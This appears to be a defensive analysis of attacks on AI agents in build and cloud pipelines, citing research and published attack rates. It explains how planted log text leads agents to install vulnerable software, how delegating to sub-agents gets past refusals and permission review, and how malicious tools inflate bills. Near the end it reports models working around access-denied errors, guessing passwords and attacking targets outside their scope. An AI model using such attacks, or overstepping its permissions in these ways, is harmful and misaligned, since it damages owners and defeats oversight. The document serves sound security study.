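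The other vendors' agents failed at different points. Google's agent did not enforce a restriction the operator had set, and Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. With OpenAI's agent, one stage of a workflow could leave material in a shared folder, and the next stage treated that material as trusted. Most of this comes from Meged, and Help Net Security gives no success rates. But GitInject independently supports his main point, since its token thefts also combined a permitted file read with a permitted public comment.

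At least one real attack has crossed from one workflow to another in this way. In the Clinejection incident, which Wang and colleagues cite from an analysis by the security company Snyk, an attacker put a prompt injection in an issue. The agent handling the issue had no need to publish software, but the attacker combined the injection with a poisoned cache (a store of files that workflows reuse) to compromise the workflow that published releases. This made an unauthorised release possible.

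### Logs that visitors help to write

Build pipelines also produce logs, which some agents read to repair failed builds. Isbarov and colleagues tried an attack in which a failing test put instructions in its error message. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved an official release label onto unreviewed code. When the attack came from an outsider's account, the agent would have obeyed the instructions, but the workflow never started because GitHub left out information it required.

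An agent that repairs running services has less protection of this kind, since a public website must accept requests from strangers. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines whether someone who can only send such requests could steer the agent. It considers telemetry, which includes logs, performance measurements and records of requests as they pass between services.

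The paper's tool, AIOpsDoom, first probes the public parts of a system to learn what software it runs and which faulty requests might leave an error in the logs. It then sends requests containing a short text that gives a false cause for the error and suggests a repair. If the agent isn't already running, a burst of more errors can set off the alert that starts it. In the paper's example, the agent reads that the database software is incompatible and reinstalls an old version with a known flaw, which the attacker then uses to break in.

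The planted text contains a wrong but plausible answer to the question the agent is already investigating, a technique Pasquini and colleagues call "adversarial reward-hacking". This makes the text harder to detect than an order to ignore earlier instructions. The false repair also resembles a common fix, so an engineer who has to approve it may see nothing unusual.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that it evaded three defences against prompt injection: PromptShields, Prompt-Guard 2 and DataSentinel. Both models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would accept the false diagnosis. The researchers assumed that the system's owner did not know about this kind of attack.

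The proposed defence, AIOpsShield, cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it. It can neutralise text that comes from users because log entries follow regular formats and that text rarely matters for diagnosing a fault. In its developers' tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its normal work. Support tickets can start an investigation just as alerts can, but the method probably suits them less well than logs because the user's own words are often the main evidence in a ticket.

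Cloud providers' activity logs have the same weakness. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) note in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that these logs record some values exactly as the caller supplied them, including the names of stored files and the text with which a program identifies itself. Their system uses an agent to investigate intruders who touch a decoy storage folder, so the agent reads text that attackers can write.

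They would separate what the provider recorded from what the caller supplied, limit the length of the caller's text, and mark it as data before the model sees it. Their prototype does not yet do most of this. Marking also works only if the model treats marked text as data, and David C doubts it always will. Removing the caller's text avoids that problem but may remove evidence the agent needs.

### How text gains rank inside the agent's software

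Each part of a model's input has a label showing where it came from. The developer's standing instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool results, such as the contents of a file or log. Providers train models to follow the higher ranks and to treat tool results as information. The program around the model, often called a harness, assigns these labels. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can get a harness to give untrusted text a higher rank than it had when it arrived.

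In their first example, the researchers used a file in a code repository to instruct Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The agent inspected the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. The researchers then changed the file so that the agent would delegate the job to a sub-agent, a second agent that works on part of a task. The harness presented the job to the sub-agent as a message from the user, and the sub-agent started the server.

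They repeated this with automatic permission review, in which a separate model approves or blocks the agent's actions. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it because the user seemed to have explicitly approved it. The approval had actually come from the main agent, which had repeated text from the attacker's file.

Other harness features can give text more authority in the same way. If an attacker's file leads an agent to schedule a task, the harness delivers the task's stored text as a user message, perhaps long after the agent read the file. Some harnesses also let an agent store a long-running goal, which they keep resending as a user message until the agent completes it.

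An attacker can gain still more by getting the agent to install a custom sub-agent, because the harness loads its description as standing instructions. Skills, which are stored instructions for a particular kind of work, can gain rank twice, because the harness loads a skill's summary as standing instructions and presents its main text as a user message when the agent uses the skill. The main tests by He and colleagues leave out the route through skills, though their paper describes it.

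They tested six coding agents on 13 malicious goals, such as stealing a key, deleting a database or setting up a recurring job for the attacker. As a baseline, they tried three known kinds of injection that give the injected text no more authority than a tool result. Five of the six agents carried out at most one goal under any of these methods, and Claude Code, Codex and Kimi carried out none. Gemini CLI did worst, carrying out seven goals under one method. With automatic review, which three of the agents offer, none of the baseline attacks succeeded.

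When the attack went through a sub-agent, it achieved each of the 13 goals at least once in up to ten attempts against all six agents, and also against the three with automatic review. Individual attempts succeeded 32% of the time against Claude Code without review and every time against Codex. Most failures came before the text had gained authority. After that, between 87% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the agent and whether it used review.

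Attacks through scheduled tasks and stored goals also achieved all 13 attack goals in each of the four set-ups that He and colleagues tried. They had turned review off in two of these set-ups because the harness did not show the reviewer the stored text.

Results for custom sub-agents depended on whether the harmful code was visible. When the standing instructions contained the code, Claude Code refused all 13 goals, while OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, carried out all of them. When the instructions only referred to a separate script, every agent achieved every goal, and 62% to 100% of attempts succeeded. The models tended to follow the instructions without opening the script.

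The comparison with the baseline is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers changed the wording as well as the rank. For Claude Code, they also split the text over two files because it treated direct orders to delegate as suspicious. GitInject sent identical instructions by both routes and often got different results, which is separate evidence that rank matters. He et al. confirm that the instruction files in those attacks enter Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with the rank of a user message.

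Operations agents may be open to the same attack. Pasquini and colleagues describe systems in which one agent diagnoses a fault and passes its findings to another that can run commands. If the harness presents those findings as a user's request, a fake fix that an outsider planted in a log would reach the second agent as if the user had asked for it. But He and colleagues tested only coding agents setting up a small web application, so we don't yet know whether this works in a cloud operations pipeline.

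## How agents come to spend resources their owner did not approve

An agent can harm its owner using only the access it was given, by doing permitted work too many times or on too large a scale. Cloud permissions do little to prevent this because they rarely limit how much an agent can use. When an attacker deliberately runs up the owner's bill while the service keeps running, security specialists call it denial of wallet. Agents also run up large bills without an attack.

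### Tokens, paid calls and machines

Suppose the shop writes its own agent to repair the payment application. This agent can spend the shop's money in three ways. It uses tokens, and the model's provider charges more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. It makes paid calls to other services, such as log queries or searches in a commercial database. It can also rent cloud machines, and AWS charges for the time they run and the data they send out.

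A machine that an agent starts keeps costing money until someone turns it off, even after the agent has finished and its temporary credentials have expired, whereas token and call charges stop when the agent does. An agent can therefore run up a large bill in a few turns while using only a few cents' worth of tokens. A rule against deleting resources, like the one AWS applies to its DevOps Agent, protects the owner's data but also prevents the agent from removing machines it no longer needs.

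### What a long loop costs

A language model stores nothing between calls, so the software around it resends the whole history for each decision the agent makes.

Let *S* be the number of tokens in the starting context, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. In each turn the model writes *o* tokens to call a tool, and the tool returns *r* tokens. The model reads *S* tokens on the first turn, *S* + (*o* + *r*) on the second and *S* + 2(*o* + *r*) on the third. Over *T* turns, the additions come to (*o* + *r*) × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*T* − 1)), and the sum in the second bracket equals *T*(*T* − 1)/2. If the provider charges *p_in* for each token read and *p_out* for each token written, the loop costs:

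cost = *p_in* × [*S* × *T* + (*o* + *r*) × *T*(*T* − 1)/2] + *p_out* × *o* × *T*

For example, an agent might start with a context of 5,000 tokens, then write 500 tokens and get 1,500 back in each turn, at prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

| Turns | Reading the starting context | Re-reading earlier turns | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.20 | $0.36 | $0.10 | $0.66 |
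| 50 | $1.00 | $9.80 | $0.50 | $11.30 |
| 100 | $2.00 | $39.60 | $1.00 | $42.60 |

In this example, ten times as many turns cost about 65 times as much, because the cost of re-reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. From the ninth turn on, re-reading costs more than everything else combined. The first turn costs 3 cents and the hundredth costs 82 cents, although the model writes the same amount in both.

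An agent would spend $6.60 on ten separate ten-turn tasks, but $42.60 on a single task if it got stuck in a loop for a hundred turns. A large tool result also costs more the earlier it arrives. If the shop's agent reads a 20,000-token log on the fifth turn of a hundred, the model reads that log again on each of the remaining 95 turns. At 8 cents per reading, those 95 readings cost $7.60.

Real bills are often lower than the formula's estimate because many providers cache the part of the history that a model has already processed and charge less when the agent sends it again. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, the hundred-turn loop would cost about $5.90 and the ten-turn loop about 24 cents, so the long loop would still cost some 25 times as much.

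Each model also has a maximum context length. In the example, the context passes 200,000 tokens by the hundredth turn. Many agents use compaction to stay within the limit, replacing older turns with a summary. This slows the growth in cost, but the agent may lose details it needs to finish.

### Tools that prolong the work

Companies often connect their agents to tools that someone else wrote. Many of these tools come from a tool server, a service that offers tools to agents, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model reads the server's tool descriptions and results, so whoever runs the server can influence how long the agent keeps working.

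*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls one tool server and cannot change the agent, the model or the user's request. The malicious tool keeps its name and returns the correct result, but only after the agent has called it several times and written a long piece of filler with each call. The server answers the early calls with progress notices and requests a corrected version if the agent shortens the filler. To the model, this looks like a tool with a tedious procedure. The researchers used an automated search to refine the wording, aiming to make runs as long as possible without spoiling the answer.

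Tests of the attack covered six models and 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. Output increased most for Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query on one collection instead of 87, or 658 times as many. In 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and collection, the attack prolonged the work and the agent still answered correctly. Without the attack, the agents answered 84% to 100% of queries correctly.

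An owner who checks only the answers would therefore have little reason to suspect anything. Zhou and colleagues also gave the full record of each run to two models trained to judge safety, and each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. These models check for harmful content, and the runs contained none. A limit on tokens or tool calls capped the cost, but the attack mostly continued within that limit.

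For companies that run models on their own hardware, the attack uses up capacity. An ordinary job sharing the machine ran at about half its normal speed, and energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. All of these results come from a simulator in which each task needed one tool and the tools returned prepared answers.

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used simpler tools and no automated search. They added 14 malicious tools to a list of ordinary ones and let the agent choose from the full list. Some prompted the agent to repeat a check. Others led it through several stages of analysis and back to the first, or prompted side tasks such as testing unusual cases. Each call seemed a reasonable response to the last result, but together the calls formed a loop.

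The increase in token use depended heavily on the type of agent. With a simple general-purpose agent, total token use rose by a factor of at most 14.6. With Qwen-Code, a full coding assistant, it rose by a factor of 5.5 to 142, depending on the model. The largest increase was with MiniMax-M2, which went from an average of 45,900 tokens per problem to 6.5 million, and from 82 seconds to about 38 minutes. These averages come from only seven coding problems, each run five times.

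Lee and colleagues did not try to preserve the answers, and the damage varied by task. On a set of hard science questions, most models were about as accurate as before, so an owner would have noticed the attack only from the bill. On a programming test, three of the six models fell below 10% accuracy. Some of the Qwen-Code runs used up their whole allowance and produced nothing.

Token use still rose as much as 15 times with a method that makes the model reason more briefly at each step, because the malicious tools add steps rather than lengthen them. In most comparisons, these tools cost the owner at least as much when mixed with useful tools as when they were the only tools available, perhaps because the useful calls made the repetition harder for the model to detect.

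### The same idea with real bills

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested an attack like Zhou and colleagues', but outside a simulator. They put the tedious procedure into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and presented it as a check that the data was up to date. They ran the agent with three commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models often avoided much of the extra output by writing a short script to generate the filler. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens for a request, even at the strongest setting. But the number of tokens it read rose from 13,337 to 218,697, a factor of 16.4, because every additional call sent the growing history again. Across the three models and three attack strengths, the number of tokens read rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4.

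At list prices, the strongest attack raised the cost of a Gemini request from about 2 cents to 29 cents, and of a Claude request from 19 cents to $1.01. These figures are upper limits, because 91% to 95% of what the models read in the strongest attacks came from a cache. The Claude request, the more expensive of the two, failed to return the expected result after Claude filled its context and had to compact it.

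OpenClaw also loads the instructions of every enabled skill into every call to the model. A long skill therefore increases *S* in the formula for all the agent's work, even if the agent never uses it. Many orchestration pipelines run agents on a schedule with nobody watching, and such an agent could invoke a malicious skill repeatedly. Dong and colleagues turned schedules off during their tests to limit their bill.

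The three research groups count different things, so their multipliers do not rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the multiplier counts | Highest multiplier | Average or median tokens, before and after | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Max Tokens (Zhou and colleagues) | Tokens the model writes | 658 | 87 to 57,255 | Simulator |
| Overthinking Loops (Lee and colleagues) | Tokens the model reads and writes | 142 | 45,900 to 6.5 million | Coding assistant, seven problems |
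| Clawdrain (Dong and colleagues) | Tokens the model reads, including cached text | 16.4 | 13,337 to 218,697 | OpenClaw with commercial models |

A high multiplier can reflect low normal token use. Under the attack by Zhou and colleagues, Seed-32B wrote about 85,000 tokens per query on one collection, more than Mistral Large, but its multiplier was only 66 because it normally wrote about 1,300. In the coding tests by Lee and colleagues, GLM-4.6 used 33.8 million tokens per problem, five times as many as MiniMax-M2, but had a lower multiplier.

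At the example prices, Mistral's 57,255 written tokens would cost about $1.15, and GLM's 33.8 million tokens would cost at least $135 without a caching discount. Clawdrain's comparison is also looser than the other two, because Dong and colleagues compared attacked requests with similar normal requests rather than with the same task without the attack.

In all three experiments, the agent's owner had already connected or installed the attacker's tool or skill. None tested whether a stranger could prolong the agent's work in the same way through a log line or a bug report. That seems plausible, since a model reads those as it reads a tool's messages, but the text would have to keep the agent working without a tool server that responds to each step.

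### Bills that nobody set out to create

In May 2026 an agent tried to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent asked the network's volunteers to register it so it could "create an index of the network". It mentioned a deadline the following week, when the AWS key its owner had supplied would expire. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide.

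Later that day the agent proposed to scan an entire block of addresses every hour, at 100 gigabits a second. It rented five large AWS machines for the job, according to the blog post *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026). The block contains 2^120 addresses. Even at a hundred million addresses a second, a single pass would take more than 10^20 years. The agent's credentials allowed it to rent the machines even though the scan could not be completed.

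The owner stopped the agent after about a day and reported a bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Nobody had hijacked the agent, but Lan Tian describes how some of the network's members, once they saw what it was doing, tried to waste its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and to catch it in a tarpit, a trap that keeps automated visitors busy. It is unclear how much of the bill they caused. Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, cautions that the story depends on Lan Tian's account and the owner's statements, because outsiders can't readily check the original messages.

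An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted business transactions that were under way. The article takes the case from a report by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns.

On average, the agent made over four calls a second at about $3.30 each. Each call cost four times as much as the hundredth turn in the example above, so a long history at ordinary prices doesn't easily explain the expense. The agent may have been calling a costly outside service, or sending a lot of text through an expensive model. Help Net Security doesn't specify which, and it presents the episode as a case study without naming the company.

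Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, writes that the agent ran at a global financial-services provider. By his account, it found a corrupted empty value in a ledger, its tool for formatting the record failed, and it kept trying to fix the problem. Churchill, whose company runs agents itself, relies on the same Mandiant report, so he does not independently confirm the case. If his description is right, the loop resembled the ones Lee and colleagues built on purpose. Retrying after a tool fails is often sensible, and a broken tool can cause one reasonable retry after another, just as a malicious tool can.

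Amazon's internal overruns went on for much longer. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* summarises internal discussions seen by the Financial Times. One team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. It spent $1.8 million, which was 860% over budget and implies an original budget of under $190,000. Nobody noticed the overspending for five months, and the system failed. A financial auditing tool cost $541,000 more than its team expected. A project to speed up deliveries overspent by $134,000, which went unnoticed for more than two weeks.

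Jacobs does not describe any of the three projects as an agent. They may have been ordinary programs that sent a model one item after another, in which case they are weak evidence of how agents choose what to do. They do show that metered prices can make common mistakes expensive. Amazon's senior engineers called such errors "catastrophically expensive" and said that similar ones in conventional software had been "trivially cheap". Amazon objected that these were small, isolated examples and did not represent how its teams use AI.

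### Theft of access to models

Criminals also run models at a company's expense without going through its agents. In LLMjacking, they steal a key or another cloud credential and call the model themselves. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google and Mandiant investigators found charges of more than $100,000 in a day and bills of up to $1 million. In one case, a thief made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. The stolen access supplied a service that sold supposedly unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month.

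A thief using a stolen credential may cause the same kind of sudden rise in charges as a runaway agent. Safer tools or a shorter agent loop would not help, because the thief does not use the company's agent or its tools. The owner has to revoke the credential and find out how it leaked.

An agent can leak a key that lets an attacker spend its owner's resources. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attack on METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The attacker found an exposed control page for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal the key it used to access a model provider. The attacker then no longer needed the agent, and used the key for about three weeks to consume credits that METR valued at about $600,000.

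## The case for training the model to refuse

The attacker who spent METR's credits got the key by prompting an agent for it, and a model that refused would have closed that route. Model developers put much of their security work into such refusals.

Supporters of training the model to refuse argue that AWS can't distinguish a deletion an engineer wanted from one prompted by a stranger's log line. Only the model could, because it has read both the engineer's request and the log line. A model that does this well also protects every tool at once, so if a company connects a new ticketing service, nobody has to write a policy for it first.

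Rules also cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, argues that "a well-aligned model should just know that certain actions are inappropriate", even if nothing blocks them and they would help with the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment (training a model to behave as intended) "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by its models, and treats monitoring as an added layer. OpenAI doesn't claim that training will end prompt injection, and in December 2025 it conceded that nobody may ever fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

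### Ranking, training and screening

The method relies on ranking text by source, which He and colleagues learned to exploit. OpenAI separates direct injection, where a user tries to override the developer, from indirect injection, where third-party text redirects the agent. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

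The gap is unsurprising because a user who contradicts the developer creates an obvious conflict, while a tool result often contains instructions that the agent should follow. For example, an engineer may request a rollback in a ticket, and a project's notes may specify which tests to run. A model that ignored all such text would resist every injection but could make very few repairs.

Training therefore has to teach the model to refuse while preserving its ability to do useful work. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and OpenAI now uses its attacks to train the models it releases. Google (2025) likewise trained Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples.

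Developers also put classifiers around the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes two layers. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that reads the model's tool calls and blocks those that seem dangerous. An injection then has to get past the probe, steer the model and produce a call that the second classifier accepts. Google's layers include asking the user to confirm an action, which helps little in a pipeline that runs with no user present.

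### The rates that developers publish

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can learn from failures.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, collects injections from public competitions and keeps those that work on several models. These attacks don't adapt to the model under test. Anthropic reports that an attacker drawing on 1,130 of them had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts.

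Anthropic tested coding agents with an adaptive attacker, also from Gray Swan, that had practised on the 40 test scenarios against earlier models. It made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 5, and 0.56% succeeded, compared with 7.03% against the previous version, Opus 4.8. But at least one attempt against Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, which probes reduced to four.

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, resisted 97.13% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A company that chose Sol over Astra for its pipeline would therefore be using a model that failed nearly 14 times as often on this test.

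Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat found no injection rate in Google's system card for Gemini 3. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, provides an outside figure for Gemini 4. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

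| Model | Test | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed attacks, no added safeguards | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive attacker, coding, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same, with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive test, browser, no added safeguards | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts each |
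| Claude Opus 5 | The same, with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts each |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect attacks | 0.21% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed attacks, safeguards on | – | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 attempts |

These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because the results depend on which attacks are tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI reports 27.0% for the same model because it used a larger set that included later attacks. The choice of attacks can even change the order of models. In OpenAI's own test, 2.94% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic used succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol.

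A model's resistance to attack also depends on the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th. Anthropic's adaptive tests of Opus 5 cover coding, graphical interfaces and browsers, but not repairs to a cloud service, so the shop would have to guess which result best matches its own case.

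Resistance is improving quickly, at least on these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model resists injection better than its predecessor, Opus 5.

### GrantBox and real cloud tools

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with tools like those in a cloud pipeline. Their test environment, GrantBox, connected an agent to ten real tool servers offering 122 sensitive tools, some of which manage machines and databases on Alibaba's cloud. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 hijacking instructions, each with a plausible reason. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen hijacking instructions, making 500 cases for each model and type of agent.

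Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average against agents that chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.05% of the time against agents that wrote a complete plan first. The attacks included attempts to exhaust the owner's resources.

| Model | All attacks, step by step | All attacks, planning first | Resource exhaustion, step by step | Resource exhaustion, planning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
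| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% | 84.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% | 96.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% | 75.9% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% | 75.9% | 82.1% |

A plan gives the agent something to check unexpected instructions against. It also makes the agent less flexible, which is a serious drawback in incident repair, where the third step often depends on the result of the second. The models sometimes flagged an action as irreversible and requested confirmation, but an unattended pipeline has nobody to confirm it.

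All four models date from before 2026, and the best current ones would probably do much better. On an earlier Gray Swan test, attack rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Their successors' rates of 8.5% and 2.3% come from different tests, but the drop is so large that the change of test probably doesn't explain all of it.

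That improvement doesn't extend to every new model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can run on their own machines, failed 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks on Gray Swan's tracker. A more capable model also doesn't necessarily resist attacks better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that skill at following complex instructions makes a model easier to manipulate. In Anthropic's browser test without added safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5.

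GrantBox also left out classifiers and other defences, so its figures measure the models alone. But its attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could revise them might have done better against those four models.

### Attackers who adapt and keep trying

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic cites this work when it warns against relying on fixed tests.

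In a more recent case, Anthropic hired an outside firm to test auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found an attack success rate of 0.00%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Rehberger arranged an ordinary task so that the agent's own way of completing it led to his code, and he never told the model to do anything harmful. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help much against an attack like this, because the attacker's text contains no order for the model to reject.

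Even a model with a low failure rate can be unsafe in a pipeline that reads strangers' text all day. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
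|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% failure rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". A stranger who can put text in the shop's logs by visiting its website can easily make 100 attempts. For the chance of a breach across those attempts to stay at 1%, the model could fail only about once in 10,000.

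Real attempts are not independent, though. At a success rate of 0.56% per attempt, the formula predicts that 200 attempts per scenario would break about 27 of Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 100. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%.

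Attacks seem to succeed mostly in scenarios that suit the attacker, while in others hundreds of attempts fail. The formula therefore overstates the risk for an average pipeline. But the shop doesn't know which sort of pipeline it has, and if it has a weak one, its risk is higher than the average rate suggests.

An attacker can also reuse a successful attack. In the GitInject tests, repeating an attack on the same model never changed the result, so a text that worked once could compromise many companies' agents if posted on a public page.

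Anthropic points out that its test favours the attacker in two respects, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Repeated attempts help detection only if someone records and reviews the agent's refusals. The test also favours the model in one respect, because the coding attacker had practised on earlier models rather than on Opus 5.

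### Tools that run without the model

A model can refuse only the requests that reach it. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws they named CoreBreak. Normally, the model names a tool and its inputs in a structured message, and the software around it runs the tool. In the flawed products, that software accepted similar messages from other sources without checking that the model had produced them (The Hacker News, 2026). On several of the attack paths, the model never ran, so it had no opportunity to refuse.

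An attacker needed a different kind of access for each of the three companies' products. In AWS's AgentCore Harness, a signed-in caller could include a tool call in a request, and the harness could run it directly. In Google's Agent Development Kit, someone able to alter a session's history could forge a person's approval for a sensitive tool. In two Vercel packages, malicious code already inside the sandbox could use tools outside it, including ones that look up secrets or deploy software.

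AWS now rejects tool calls that come from the caller. Google checks each approval against the original request, and Vercel ties each tool call to one that the model made. All three companies had released their fixes by the end of July. Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness is built on Strands, an open-source AWS kit that still had a similar shortcut on 5 August. AWS has warned developers in its documentation not to let callers write the message history.

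An attacker can do only what the agent's tools allow, and the published advisories don't establish whether anyone exploited these flaws. The flaws are ordinary programming errors, so they don't count against refusal training itself. But training a model to refuse more reliably could not have stopped a tool call that bypassed the model.

### Overreach without an attacker

Models also exceed their task when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested how its models behave after hitting a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the job in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The tests were mostly low-stakes and left out safeguards that might have stopped the workarounds.

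This habit is risky where an agent can borrow a stronger role, as the shop's public agent could through the financial interpreter.

OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, and OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low. But it sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated programs broader permissions than the task required. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic similarly caught Opus 5 trying to get around network restrictions. An early version of the model guessed passwords after an accidental logout.

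In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned scope without being told to. OpenAI's launch announcement left out this kind of independent finding, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Training against prompt injection doesn't address this behaviour, because there is no outside instruction. Better judgement by the model might, and the developers' case is fairly strong here. When a role permits an action and there is no attacker, a filter for planted text has nothing to catch, and the model may be the only component able to detect that the user wouldn't want the action.

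### What a lower rate is worth

Supporters of refusal training can accept these limits and still argue that it prevents a lot of harm. At the rates in Anthropic's coding test, 10,000 injection attempts would succeed about 703 times against Opus 4.8, 56 times against Opus 5, and 18 times against Opus 5 with probes. If a narrow role made nine out of ten successful injections harmless, about 70 would still do damage with Opus 4.8, six with Opus 5, and two with Opus 5 and probes.

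This arithmetic assumes that an attack that fools the model is no more likely than any other to get past the remaining barriers. Rehberger's attack is a reason to doubt this, since it got past both the model and auto mode. But the outer barriers offer little protection against some attacks. When a malicious instruction file leads an agent to overlook a flaw in someone's code, the agent doesn't need a forbidden tool, so its refusal to follow the file is the most direct protection.

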